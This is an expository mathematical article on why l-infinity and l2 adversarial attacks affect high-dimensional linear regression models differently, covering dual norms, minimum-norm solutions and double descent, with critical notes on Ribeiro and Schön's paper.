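# Why l-infinity and l2 adversarial attacks behave differently on high-dimensional linear models

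## How does the norm of an attack decide its effect on a linear model?

An adversarial attack is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, chosen to make the model's prediction as wrong as possible. The best-known attacks target image classifiers. An attacker alters the pixels of a photograph too faintly for a person to notice, and a neural network that labeled the original correctly gives the altered version a different label. Linear models, which predict by adding up weighted inputs, have the same weakness. Researchers often use them to study its causes because their mathematics is simple enough to work out by hand.

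The size of an adversarial change to an input is usually measured with one of two norms. The l-infinity norm is the largest amount by which any single feature changes, and the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. In *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, Ribeiro and Schön (2022) simulated linear models with more features than training examples and found that adding features made the models steadily more vulnerable to l-infinity attacks but, over the same range, less vulnerable to l2 attacks. The explanation starts from the fact that each kind of attack shifts a linear model's output in proportion to a different norm of the model's weights.

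### Linear regression, norms and the attack budget

A linear regression model takes an input x, which is a list of m numbers called features, and multiplies each feature by a weight. The sum of the products is the prediction:

βᵀx = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

Here β is the list of weights. A model of flat prices might have floor area, age and distance to the nearest station as its features, with a positive weight on the first and negative weights on the other two. Training sets the weights from n examples with known outputs y. The usual measure of the trained model is its risk R, the expected squared error (y − βᵀx)² on a new example.

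A norm turns a list of numbers, v, into a single size. The l1 norm, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. The l2 norm, ‖v‖₂, is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the l-infinity norm, ‖v‖∞, is the largest absolute value. For the vector (3, −4), the norms are 7, 5 and 4.

The attacker adds a vector Δx to the input, and the attack budget δ caps the norm of Δx. An l-infinity attacker can change every feature by up to δ. An l2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, so a large change to one feature leaves less room to change the others. Most work on adversarial examples uses one of these two norms (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*). For CIFAR, a standard collection of small colour images, the most common budget is an l-infinity budget of 8/255, with pixel values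 scaled from 0 to 1.

One argument for the l-infinity norm comes from the limited precision of digital images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that these images often use 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. A sensible classifier should not react to a change smaller than that in every pixel. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, thought this reasonable but arbitrary. A change of a given size in one corner pixel has the same l-infinity norm as a change of that size in every pixel, but no human observer would call the two equally large.

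With a norm and a budget fixed, the adversarial risk is the risk in the presence of the attacker:

R_adv = E[ max over ‖Δx‖ ≤ δ of (y − βᵀ(x + Δx))² ]

Because the maximum is inside the expectation, the attacker knows the weights, the input and the true output, and picks a separate Δx for each example.

### The worst change within the budget

Because the model is linear, the attack shifts the prediction by exactly βᵀΔx, whatever the input. The attacker's goal is therefore always to make the sum of the products βᵢΔxᵢ as large or as negative as possible without exceeding the budget.

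Hölder's inequality puts a ceiling on that sum. Write ‖v‖_p for the general norm (|v₁|^p + … + |vₘ|^p)^(1/p), which gives the l1 and l2 norms at p = 1 and p = 2 and approaches the l-infinity norm as p grows. If 1/p + 1/q = 1, then

|βᵀΔx| ≤ ‖β‖_q ‖Δx‖_p ≤ δ‖β‖_q

The exponent q is the dual of p, meaning 1/p + 1/q = 1. For an l2 attack, p = 2, so q = 2. For an l-infinity attack, 1/p is zero, so q = 1. An l-infinity attacker can therefore shift the output by at most δ‖β‖₁, and an l2 attacker by at most δ‖β‖₂.

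Both attackers can reach the upper bound on how far they can shift the output. The l-infinity constraint limits each feature separately, so the attacker can maximise each product βᵢΔxᵢ independently by moving feature i by the full δ, upward if its weight is positive and downward if it is negative. Each product then equals δ|βᵢ|, and the total is δ‖β‖₁. The best change depends only on the signs of the weights. The l2 constraint limits the changes to all features together. The sum βᵀΔx equals ‖β‖₂‖Δx‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the best change points along β, with Δx = δβ/‖β‖₂, and shifts the output by δ‖β‖₂. This attacker changes the features with the largest weights most.

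For example, let a model with three features have β = (2, −1, 2), so that ‖β‖₁ = 5 and ‖β‖₂ = 3, and let the budget be δ = 0.3 in either norm. For the input x = (1, 1, 1), the true output is y = 4 and the model predicts 3. Because the prediction is already too low, the attacker reverses the signs of both changes to push it lower.

| Attack | Change to the input | Shift in the prediction | New prediction | Squared error |
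|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| l2 | (−0.2, 0.1, −0.2) | −0.9 | 2.1 | 3.61 |
| l-infinity | (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3) | −1.5 | 1.5 | 6.25 |

The shifts are 0.3 × 3 and 0.3 × 5, matching the formulas. The l-infinity change has a Euclidean length of about 0.52, well over 0.3, so equal budgets in the two norms do not make the attacks equally strong.

For exponents between these cases, the best change to feature i has the sign of βᵢ and a size proportional to |βᵢ|^(q/p), scaled to use the full budget. At p = 2, the power q/p is 1, so the change is proportional to the weights. As p grows, the power falls toward 0 and the changes to all features approach the same size. At the opposite extreme, an l1 attacker puts the whole budget on the feature with the largest absolute weight and shifts the output by δ‖β‖∞, or 0.6 in the example.

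The argument holds for any norm, not only the l_p norms. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) state it in this general form in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, using the dual norm ‖β‖_*, which they define as the largest value of |βᵀx| over all x of norm at most 1. This is the largest change that an attacker with a budget of 1 can make to the model's output.

### From the shift to the adversarial risk

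Let e = y − βᵀx be the error before the attack, and let r = βᵀΔx be the shift. By scaling the worst-case change up or down, the attacker can make r any number between −δ‖β‖_q and δ‖β‖_q, and Hölder's inequality rules out anything beyond. The new squared error is

(e − r)² = e² − 2er + r²

and it is largest at the end of the interval where r has the opposite sign to e. If e is zero, either end will do. The largest squared error is therefore

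(|e| + δ‖β‖_q)²

In the three-feature example this gives (1 + 0.9)² = 3.61 and (1 + 1.5)² = 6.25, matching the table. Ribeiro and Schön prove the identity as the first lemma of their paper, and taking the expectation over new examples turns it into a formula for the adversarial risk. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues list several papers with earlier variants of the result. The identity removes the inner maximisation, so the damage to a linear regression model can be computed from the error and one norm of the weights, without searching for an attack.

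Multiplying out the square and taking expectations gives

R_adv = R + δ²‖β‖_q² + 2δ‖β‖_q E|e|

The last term is awkward, because it contains the average absolute error while most theory about linear regression concerns the average squared error R. Two standard inequalities get rid of it. The term is never negative, so dropping it gives a lower bound. By Jensen's inequality E|e| is at most √R, and substituting √R completes the square:

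R + δ²‖β‖_q² ≤ R_adv ≤ (√R + δ‖β‖_q)²

Since (a + b)² is at most 2(a² + b²), the right-hand side is at most twice the left-hand side. The adversarial risk therefore lies between R + δ²‖β‖_q² and twice that quantity.

The ratio is close to 1 when one of the two parts is much larger than the other, and it reaches 2 only when √R equals δ‖β‖_q and every example has the same absolute error. For normally distributed errors, E|e| is about 0.80√R, so the ratio is at most about 1.80. An uncertainty of up to a factor of two is too large to rank two models of similar robustness, but it is small enough to study how robustness changes as the number of features grows from a hundred to ten thousand, because the norms can change by much larger factors over that range.

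Ribeiro and Schön's upper bound, with a training average in place of the expectation, is also the exact worst-case error for an attacker who can vary the budget from one training example to the next. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) shows that if only the root-mean-square of those budgets has to stay within δ, the worst average squared error over the training set is exactly (√R̂ + δ‖β‖_*)², where R̂ is the average squared error without an attack. This attacker uses smaller perturbations on examples the model already predicts well and larger ones where the error is already large. Limiting the attacker to the same δ on every example lowers the worst average squared error, but never to less than half of this value.

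The bound is useful because it splits the adversarial risk into two quantities that theorists already know how to study, the ordinary risk R and the term δ‖β‖_q. Only the second depends on the attack, so two attacks with the same δ on the same model can differ in effect only as far as ‖β‖₁ and ‖β‖₂ differ. If a model's ordinary risk stays bounded, its adversarial risk can grow without limit only if δ‖β‖_q does.

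The same duality applies to classification. In regression every shift in the output adds to the error, but a classifier's label changes only when the shift carries the output across the decision boundary. For a linear classifier that labels by the sign of βᵀx + b, where b is a constant offset, the smallest change to x that reaches the boundary has norm |βᵀx + b| / ‖β‖_q (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). The numerator is the output's distance from zero, where the label changes, and the denominator is again the dual norm of the weights.

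### How far the two norms can differ

The two attacks differ through the norm ratio, ‖β‖₁/‖β‖₂, which lies between 1 and √m. The square of ‖β‖₁ equals the sum of the squared weights plus nonnegative cross terms, so ‖β‖₁ is at least ‖β‖₂. ‖β‖₁ is also the dot product of β with the vector of its signs, whose Euclidean length is at most √m, so ‖β‖₁ is at most √m‖β‖₂.

With 10,000 features, that is a range from 1 to 100. In every row of the following table, the weights have an l2 norm of 1, so an l2 attack with a budget of 0.01 shifts the output by 0.01.

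| Weights (m = 10,000, ‖β‖₂ = 1) | Norm ratio | Shift from an l-infinity attack, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| A single nonzero weight | 1 | 0.01 |
| Weights proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 7.6 | 0.076 |
| 100 equal weights, the rest zero | 10 | 0.10 |
| Independent Gaussian weights | about 80 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 equal weights | 100 | 1.00 |

The Gaussian figure comes from the average absolute value of a standard normal variable, √(2/π) or about 0.80. The l1 norm of m such weights is close to 0.80m and the l2 norm is close to √m, so their ratio is close to √(2m/π). Random weights thus come within about 20 per cent of the maximum. In the second row, all 10,000 weights are nonzero, but a few large ones account for most of the vector's size and the ratio stays under 8. Counting nonzero weights is therefore not enough to tell whether a vector is dense. Here, a vector is dense when its size is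 spread over most of its entries and sparse when a few entries account for most of it.

The norm ratio ‖β‖₁/‖β‖₂ also measures how much more an attacker can change the output than a random change with the same l-infinity norm typically does. If each feature independently moves up or down by δ with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel, and their sum has mean zero and standard deviation δ‖β‖₂. An attacker who chooses the signs can change the output by δ‖β‖₁. With 10,000 equal weights, choosing the signs multiplies the typical effect by 100.

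Training on random noise is a weak defence because random changes almost never resemble the one that does the harm. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network, a type of neural network, on digits with a random +δ or −δ added to each pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits, hardly better than the 89.4% of a network with ordinary training. A network trained on worst-case changes misclassified 17.9%. The 86.2% and 17.9% figures come from somewhat different set-ups, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

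### The linear explanation of adversarial examples

The idea that many tiny changes add up to a large one comes from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues. Earlier guesses had attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed instead that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to cause them. Their argument is the l-infinity calculation above. If an attacker moves each of the m features by δ in the direction of the sign of its weight, the output shifts by δm times the average absolute weight. The l-infinity norm of the change stays at δ however many features there are, but the shift can grow in proportion to m. They called the effect "accidental steganography" because the model responds to a faint signal that happens to align with its weights, even when much stronger signals are present.

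To show that a linear model fails in this way, Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. It misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits and 99% of digits under an l-infinity attack with δ = 0.25. The sign attack is the exact worst case for this model. A change of up to 0.25 per pixel is not small when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this budget by arguing that the pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits easily. Tanay and Griffin replied that people can easily see these changes, which makes them a poor model of the imperceptible changes that fool deep networks on photographs.

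Their more basic objection was that the unattacked output βᵀx grows in proportion to m, just as the attack's shift does, provided that the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, so the ratio of the two stays constant. They tested this by enlarging the MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, adding a little noise, and training a linear support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes) at each size. Both versions had an error rate of 2.7%. Getting 99% of the test digits misclassified took an attack with an l2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Dividing each length by the square root of the number of pixels gives a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the model was no easier to fool with fifty times as many features.

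The experiment is sound, and the algebra of norms explains its results. Suppose we replace each pixel with k identical copies and split its weight β equally among them. The predictions and the l1 norm of the weights stay the same, because k copies of β/k add up to β, but the l2 norm falls by a factor of √k. An l-infinity attack with a fixed budget therefore keeps its full effect, while an l2 attack needs √k times the budget to have the same effect as before. Going from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 makes k about 51 and √k about 7.1, which predicts a required l2 length of roughly 33. This is close to the experiment's 31, given that interpolated pixels are not exact copies. In Tanay and Griffin's own data, the larger images are nearly seven times harder to attack under the l2 norm and no harder under l-infinity, yet they regarded the choice of norm as a technical point of little practical importance,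 apart from fixing the direction of the attack.

The objection assumes that the output βᵀx grows in proportion to m, which happens only if the products βᵢxᵢ tend to share a sign, as they do when extra pixels repeat information in the existing ones. If the features are instead isotropic, with mean zero, variance one and no correlation with each other, the products largely cancel and the output has a standard deviation of exactly ‖β‖₂. An l-infinity attack that moves each feature by δ then shifts the output by δ‖β‖₁/‖β‖₂ standard deviations. With 10,000 features and Gaussian weights, moving each feature by a twentieth of its standard deviation moves the prediction by about four of its own. If the average weight magnitude stays the same as features are added, the shift grows as m and the ordinary output as √m. The attacker's advantage therefore grows as √m, more slowly than Goodfellow and colleagues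 suggested.

A large norm ratio does not by itself make a classifier fragile. Tanay and Griffin built two classes of 100 × 100 images whose left halves were random noise. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine gave near-zero weights to the noise and nearly equal weights to all 5,000 pixels on the right, for a norm ratio of about 71. No small attack works on this classifier, because the difference between the classes adds up across the same weights as the attack. Each image lies at an l-infinity distance of about 0.5 from the decision boundary, and moving it there turns the right half grey, which a person would also place between the two classes.

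The evidence is mixed on whether the linear explanation carries over to neural networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how a network's output changes between an image and its attacked version and found that the path crosses many linear pieces, where the explanation assumes one. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution photographs to several sizes and found that neural classifiers became easier to attack as resolution rose, unlike the support vector machine on enlarged digits. This difference may be partly because real photographs gain detail with resolution, while interpolated digits do not. The researchers do not settle whether high-dimensional geometry or the design of the networks is responsible. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, list local linearity as one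 of several competing accounts and still describe the origins of adversarial attacks as mysterious.

The shift of δ‖β‖₁ is exact for a linear model, but the 2014 argument also assumes that the average absolute weight stays the same as the number of features grows. This assumption may not hold. If a fixed l2 norm is spread evenly over m features, each weight is proportional to 1/√m and the l1 norm grows as √m, not as m. If the same l2 norm is concentrated on a single feature, the l1 norm does not grow, and a training rule that shrinks the weights fast enough could hold down both norms. The minimum-norm rule, which picks the weights with the smallest l2 norm among all those that fit the training data exactly, tends to produce dense weights. Adding features can therefore help or harm a linear model under either attack, depending on which weights training produces.

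## What happens to the l2 norm of the weights as features are added?

When there are more features than training points, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. The minimum-norm solution, β̂, is the shortest of these. If the true weights have a fixed length and the features are isotropic, ‖β̂‖₂ falls roughly as 1/√m as the number of features m grows, and so does the largest shift in the prediction that an l2 attack can cause.

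### The minimum-norm solution

Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the training inputs, and let y be the list of training outputs. A weight vector b fits the data exactly if Xb = y. When m is greater than n and no training input is a weighted sum of the others, the minimum-norm solution is

β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

The formula for β̂ begins with the factor Xᵀ, so β̂ is a weighted sum of the training inputs and lies in the row space, the n-dimensional subspace of all such sums. Any other exact fit b gives the same predictions on the training inputs, so b − β̂ is perpendicular to each input and hence to β̂. By Pythagoras, ‖b‖₂² = ‖β̂‖₂² + ‖b − β̂‖₂², so b has a larger l2 norm.

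Training can produce this solution even without a penalty on large weights. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a model, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. In linear regression, each step adds a weighted sum of the training inputs to the weights. Weights that start at zero therefore stay in the row space, where β̂ is the only exact fit (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019, *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*).

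If X gains a column and the outputs stay the same, the old β̂, with a weight of zero on the new feature, still fits the data. The new minimum-norm solution therefore cannot have a larger l2 norm than the old one. Its norm is usually smaller, because the model can fit the same outputs with smaller weights spread over more columns. To find out how fast the norm falls, we need some assumptions about how the data are generated.

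### Projecting the true weights onto the row space

Suppose each output is yᵢ = xᵢᵀβ + εᵢ. Here β is now the vector of true weights, with length r = ‖β‖₂, and the noise εᵢ has mean zero and variance σ² and is independent of the inputs. Substituting y = Xβ + ε into the formula for β̂ gives

β̂ = Φβ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε, where Φ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X

The matrix Φ is the orthogonal projection onto the row space. Any part of β perpendicular to all the training inputs has no effect on the training outputs, so the minimum-norm rule sets it to zero.

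For example, with two features, one training point x = (3, 4), true weights β = (5, 0) and no noise, the output is 15 and the minimum-norm solution is (1.8, 2.4). This solution has an l2 norm of 3, while the true weights have a norm of 5. Its larger weight is on the feature whose true weight is zero.

How much of β the projection preserves depends on the angle between β and the row space. That angle is easiest to study when the inputs are rotationally invariant, meaning that rotating them leaves their distribution unchanged, as with independent standard Gaussian features. For any rotation Q, XQ then has the same distribution as X, and its row space is a rotation of X's row space. The row space is therefore a uniformly random n-dimensional subspace, and Φ is a random projection.

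Rotational invariance is a stronger condition than isotropy. Features that are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability are isotropic, but with a single training point their row space always runs along a diagonal of a hypercube, never along an axis.

### The length of a random projection

The average squared length of Φβ follows from symmetry. Only the relative position of the vector and the subspace matters, so we can hold the subspace still and rotate the vector instead. Let the subspace consist of the first n coordinates, and replace β by rz, where z is a uniformly random vector of length 1. The projection keeps the first n coordinates of z and sets the rest to zero. The squares of all m coordinates add up to 1 and have the same distribution, so each has mean 1/m. Adding n of them gives

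E‖Φβ‖₂² = (n/m) r²

The result depends on β only through its l2 norm, so a single large true weight and ten thousand small ones lead to the same average if their norms are equal.

In any one training set, the length is also likely to be close to √(n/m) r. Lemma 5.3.2 of Vershynin (2025), in *High-Dimensional Probability*, states that for some constant c and any t > 0, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−ct²n),

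(1 − t)√(n/m) r ≤ ‖Φβ‖₂ ≤ (1 + t)√(n/m) r

The proof uses a property of high-dimensional spheres. If a region covers half of the unit sphere, all but a fraction 2exp(−cms²) of the sphere lies within distance s of it, so almost every point is within a few multiples of 1/√m of the region.

Moving z by a distance s on this sphere changes the length of its first n coordinates by at most s. On half of the sphere this length is at or below its median, and nearly every other point is very close to that half, so the length is rarely much above the median. It is also rarely much below the median, by the same argument applied to the other half.

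The typical deviation is thus of order 1/√m, while the length is about √(n/m). The relative deviation is therefore of order 1/√n, so it depends on the number of training points and hardly at all on the number of features. For r = 1 and n = 100, the exact distribution gives a length of about 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.03 at m = 400, and about 0.100 with a standard deviation of 0.007 at m = 10,000.

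### The contribution of the noise

An exact fit to the training outputs also fits their noise ε, which adds the term Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε to the weights. Averaged over the noise, the squared l2 norm of this term is σ² times the sum of 1/sᵢ², where s₁, …, sₙ are the singular values of X. The singular values are the factors by which X stretches vectors along n perpendicular directions in its row space. For Gaussian inputs, the average of the sum is exactly n/(m − n − 1), which is close to n/(m − n) unless m is only slightly larger than n.

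When m is much larger than n, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular and each has a length of about √m. Adding εᵢxᵢ/m to the weights raises the prediction on training point i by about εᵢ and barely changes the others. This added vector has a length of about |εᵢ|/√m. The n added vectors are also nearly perpendicular, so their combined squared length is about σ²n/m. When m is close to n, some training inputs are almost weighted sums of the others, so fitting a separate random error at each of them takes very large weights.

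Because the noise is independent of the inputs, its cross term with Φβ averages to zero and the squared lengths add:

‖β̂‖₂² ≈ r²n/m + σ²n/(m − n)

Hastie and colleagues give this as the limit when m and n grow in proportion. Their result holds if the features are independent and identically distributed with mean zero, variance one and a finite moment of order slightly above four, even without rotational invariance. The following table applies the formula with r = σ = 1 and n = 100.

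| Features m | Signal part, r²n/m | Noise part, σ²n/(m − n) | ‖β̂‖₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.667 | 2.000 | 1.63 |
| 200 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.22 |
| 400 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.14 |

Going from 400 to 10,000 features shrinks the l2 norm of the weights by a factor of more than five, so an l2 attacker needs a perturbation more than five times as large to shift the output by the same amount. The norm ‖β̂‖₂ falls as 1/√m, the rate given in Ribeiro and Schön's 2022 slides. The conclusion of their paper gives 1/m, which is the rate for ‖β̂‖₂².

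The calculation keeps r fixed as m grows, which holds when the new features are irrelevant or when a fixed amount of signal is spread over more features. If each new feature has a true weight of the same typical size, which is close to what Goodfellow and colleagues assumed in 2014, r² grows in proportion to m. The signal part r²n/m then stays constant, so adding features no longer makes the model more robust to l2 attacks.

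Correlation between the features matters less, at least when every pair of features has the same correlation ρ and the true weights are random. Ribeiro and Schön found that in this case the signal part stays the same and the noise part is divided by 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.5 therefore doubles the noise part, but both parts still shrink as m grows.

### A bound for finite samples

The limit formula does not say how far a single finite training set might stray from it. Theorem 5 of Ribeiro and Schön is meant to fill this gap. It assumes rotationally invariant inputs, and it requires both inputs and noise to be sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer. It then states that for some constants c and C and any t below √(m/n), with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−ct²n),

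‖β̂‖₂ ≤ r(1 + t)/√(m/n) + σ(1 + t)/(C√(m/n) − 1)

The signal term comes directly from the lemma on random projections. For the noise term, the proof bounds the l2 norm of the extra weights by ‖ε‖₂ divided by the smallest of the n singular values of X. It therefore needs a lower bound on this singular value, which Lemma 6 of the paper is supposed to provide.

The proof of Lemma 6 has a gap. It relies on a theorem in Vershynin's book that is useful for tall matrices, which have many more rows than columns, but X is wide. Applied to X, the theorem gives a lower bound of √n − C(√m + t). This number cannot be positive when m exceeds n, because the theorem covers all m singular values of X, including the m − n that are zero. The proof squares the negative number and wrongly treats the result as a lower bound on the squared singular values.

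The repair is easy for Gaussian inputs. The transpose of X is a tall Gaussian matrix with the same nonzero singular values, and by a standard result, all n of them lie between √m − (√n + t) and √m + (√n + t) with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t²/2). Since ‖ε‖₂ is about σ√n, the noise term is at most about σ/(√(m/n) − 1) when t is small compared with √m − √n. This bound has the form claimed in Theorem 5, with C = 1. For σ = 1 and n = 100, the bound is 0.11 at m = 10,000, where the typical value is 0.10. It is looser at m = 400, where the bound is 1.0 and the typical value is 0.58.

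The theorem is false for some input distributions that satisfy its assumptions. Suppose each training input is a Gaussian vector multiplied by its own random factor, drawn uniformly between 0 and √3. These inputs are rotationally invariant, isotropic and sub-Gaussian. Among n inputs, the smallest factor is typically of order 1/n, and fitting the noise on such a short input takes a weight vector of length about nσ/√m. The theorem's upper bound is only about σ√(n/m), which is smaller by a factor of √n. *Random matrices acting on sets* (Plan and Vershynin, 2025) studies matrices with independent sub-Gaussian columns, such as the transpose of X, and assumes that every column has a fixed length. That condition excludes the counterexample. The error does not affect the simulations with isotropic features, because the limit formula is proved separately.

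### Double descent

The ordinary risk depends on the same two parts of the solution. The projection discards the part of β outside the row space. By Pythagoras this part has an average squared length of r²(1 − n/m), which adds directly to the risk when the features are isotropic. The weights that fit the noise add their own squared length. In the limit, the risk for m greater than n is therefore

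R = σ² + r²(1 − n/m) + σ²n/(m − n)

For m less than n, ordinary least squares has a risk of σ² + σ²m/(n − m). Both formulas go to infinity as m approaches n, so the test error peaks where the model has just enough features to fit the training data exactly, then falls again. Researchers call this pattern double descent because in many models the test error also falls before the peak, as the first useful features are added. The isotropic formula lacks this earlier descent because it assumes that the model already includes every feature that matters.

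Double descent also appears in real data. Ribeiro and Schön took ten medical measurements from each of 442 diabetes patients, turned them into varying numbers of random nonlinear features, and fitted minimum-norm models to 300 of the patients. The test error on the remaining patients followed the double-descent curve.

The second descent comes entirely from the noise term. As m grows, the model fits the noise with smaller weights, but it also loses more of the true weights. If r is greater than σ, the loss eventually outweighs the gain and the risk starts to rise again. Setting the derivative of R to zero puts the minimum at

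m/n = r/(r − σ)

Hastie and colleagues give the same location for the minimum in terms of the signal-to-noise ratio r²/σ². Ribeiro and Schön print it as r/(r + σ), in the main text and in an appendix. This must be a misprint, because that expression is always less than 1 and would put the minimum where the model has fewer features than training points.

### The l2 attack in simulation

Ribeiro and Schön tested the predictions on simulated isotropic data with n = 300 training points, r² = 2 and σ² = 1. They repeated the experiment ten times and compared the measured l2 adversarial risk with upper and lower bounds computed from the limit formulas for the risk and the norm. The measurements followed the bounds closely. Past its minimum, the ordinary risk rose with m, while the adversarial risk at δ = 2 kept falling. Their earlier simulation with n = 100, reported in *Overparametrized regression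 under ℓ2 adversarial attacks*, also showed the second descent under attack.

The limit formulas give a sense of the sizes involved. The adversarial risks in the following table also assume normally distributed errors.

| m/n | Ordinary risk | ‖β̂‖₂² | l2 adversarial risk, δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 18.8 |
| 3.41 (lowest ordinary risk) | 2.83 | 1.00 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 2.91 | 0.31 | 7.2 |
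| 100 | 2.99 | 0.03 | 4.1 |

Beyond the minimum, the ordinary risk rises by only about 6 per cent, while the adversarial risk falls by two thirds. For models with fewer features than training points, the calculated adversarial risk never falls below 13.5, even with unlimited data. Heavily overparameterized models are therefore the best against an l2 attack of this size, although they are much worse at ordinary prediction than a small model with plenty of data.

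The budget is 2 at every m, but the typical length of an isotropic input grows as √m, so the attack becomes smaller relative to the input as features are added.

Much of the gain in robustness also comes from predicting smaller values. A model that ignores its input and always predicts zero has a risk of r² + σ² = 3, and no attack can increase it. As m grows with n fixed, the minimum-norm solution retains almost none of the true weights, and its l2 norm approaches zero. Its l2 adversarial risk at δ = 2 falls toward 3 but stays above it, so always predicting zero has lower risk at this budget for every m above n. However, the l1 norm of the same weights does not shrink to zero, so the model does not become nearly trivial under an l-infinity attack.

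## What happens to the l1 norm of the weights as features are added?

Once a minimum-norm model has many more features than training points, adding more features barely changes the l1 norm of its weights. With Gaussian features, this norm levels off at about 0.8‖y‖₂, where y is the vector of training outputs. The largest shift an l-infinity attack can cause, δ‖β̂‖₁, therefore levels off too, while the largest shift from an l2 attack keeps falling as 1/√m, where m is the number of features.

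In the simplest case, there is one training point, and its m features and its output all equal 1. The minimum-norm solution then gives every feature a weight of 1/m. Going from 4 features to 100 cuts each weight from 0.25 to 0.01 and the l2 norm from 0.5 to 0.1, but the l1 norm stays at 1. An attacker who lowers every feature by δ therefore lowers the prediction by δ for any m.

With n training points, the formula β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y contains the matrix XXᵀ, whose entries are the dot products between training inputs. Because the inputs are nearly perpendicular and about √m long when m is much larger than n, this matrix is close to m times the identity, and

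β̂ ≈ Xᵀy/m

The weight on a feature is thus roughly the dot product of that feature's n training values with the n outputs, divided by m. For a Gaussian feature unrelated to the outputs, the dot product has a standard deviation of ‖y‖₂, so the average absolute weight is about 0.80‖y‖₂/m. Adding up m such weights gives

‖β̂‖₁ ≈ √(2/π) ‖y‖₂ and ‖β̂‖₂ ≈ ‖y‖₂/√m

Doubling the number of features halves the typical weight. The l1 norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values, so it stays about the same. The l2 norm shrinks by a factor of about √2, because it is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and that sum now has twice as many terms, each about a quarter as large.

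Each output has variance r² + σ², so ‖y‖₂ is about √(n(r² + σ²)). The l1 norm therefore levels off at a value that grows as √n. A heavily overparameterized model with 400 training points has about twice the l1 norm of one with 100, so an l-infinity attacker can shift its output about twice as far.

This estimate leaves out the features that do influence the outputs, and it doesn't specify how large m has to be. Both omissions matter if the true weights are sparse or if m is only a few times n.

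### The simulations and the conjecture

Ribeiro and Schön found the same pattern in simulation. They fitted minimum-norm models to n = 100 training points with isotropic features and r = σ = 1, and attacked them with a budget of δ = 2. In general, ‖β̂‖₁ lies between ‖β̂‖₂ and √m‖β̂‖₂. At m = 10,000, these bounds allow an l-infinity adversarial risk anywhere from about 2 to almost 900. Over ten repetitions, the measured l1 norm and risk both stayed close to their upper bounds.

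To explain this, they looked at the noiseless part of the weights, Φβ, where Φ is the random projection onto the row space. They projected a vector onto random subspaces 100 times for each setting and plotted both norms. The l2 norm fell as √(n/m), as the lemma on random projections predicts. The l1 norm stayed level at about 0.8√n‖β‖₂. They stated this as Conjecture 10 of their paper: for some constant c,

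E‖Φβ‖₁ = c√n ‖β‖₂

The plot's caption swaps m and n, and a slide from Ribeiro's 2022 talk on the paper has √m where the paper has √n. The paper's √n must be what was intended, because an earlier slide in the same talk describes the l1 norm as approaching a constant.

The conjecture is needed only for a lower bound on ‖Φβ‖₁. Since ‖Φβ‖₁ is at most √m‖Φβ‖₂, and ‖Φβ‖₂ is close to √(n/m)‖β‖₂, the l1 norm cannot be much larger than √n‖β‖₂ however many features there are. But the general inequalities between the two norms would also allow the l1 norm to shrink as 1/√m, as the l2 norm does. The difference between the two attacks depends on the l1 norm not shrinking this way.

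Ribeiro and Schön did prove that ‖Φβ‖₁ concentrates around its mean. Their proof first bounds how much the l1 norm can change when one projection Φ₁ replaces another, Φ₂:

|‖Φ₁β‖₁ − ‖Φ₂β‖₁| ≤ ‖(Φ₁ − Φ₂)β‖₁ ≤ √m ‖(Φ₁ − Φ₂)β‖₂ ≤ √m ‖β‖₂ ‖Φ₁ − Φ₂‖

The last factor is the most that the matrix Φ₁ − Φ₂ can stretch any vector. A function that never changes by more than L times the change in its input is called Lipschitz with constant L, and here L = √m‖β‖₂. Such a function differs from its mean by more than s with probability at most 2exp(−kms²/L²), for some constant k, by a general theorem about random n-dimensional subspaces of an m-dimensional space. Setting s = t√n‖β‖₂ cancels m and reduces the bound to 2exp(−kt²n). The paper omits the 2 and k, which does not affect the argument.

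When m is much larger than n, the actual standard deviation of ‖Φβ‖₁ is about 0.56‖β‖₂, whatever n and m are. With 100 training points and a true weight vector of length 1, the l1 norm is about 8.0, give or take 0.6. Nearly all of this variation comes from the length of the projection, and very little from how evenly that length is spread across its entries.

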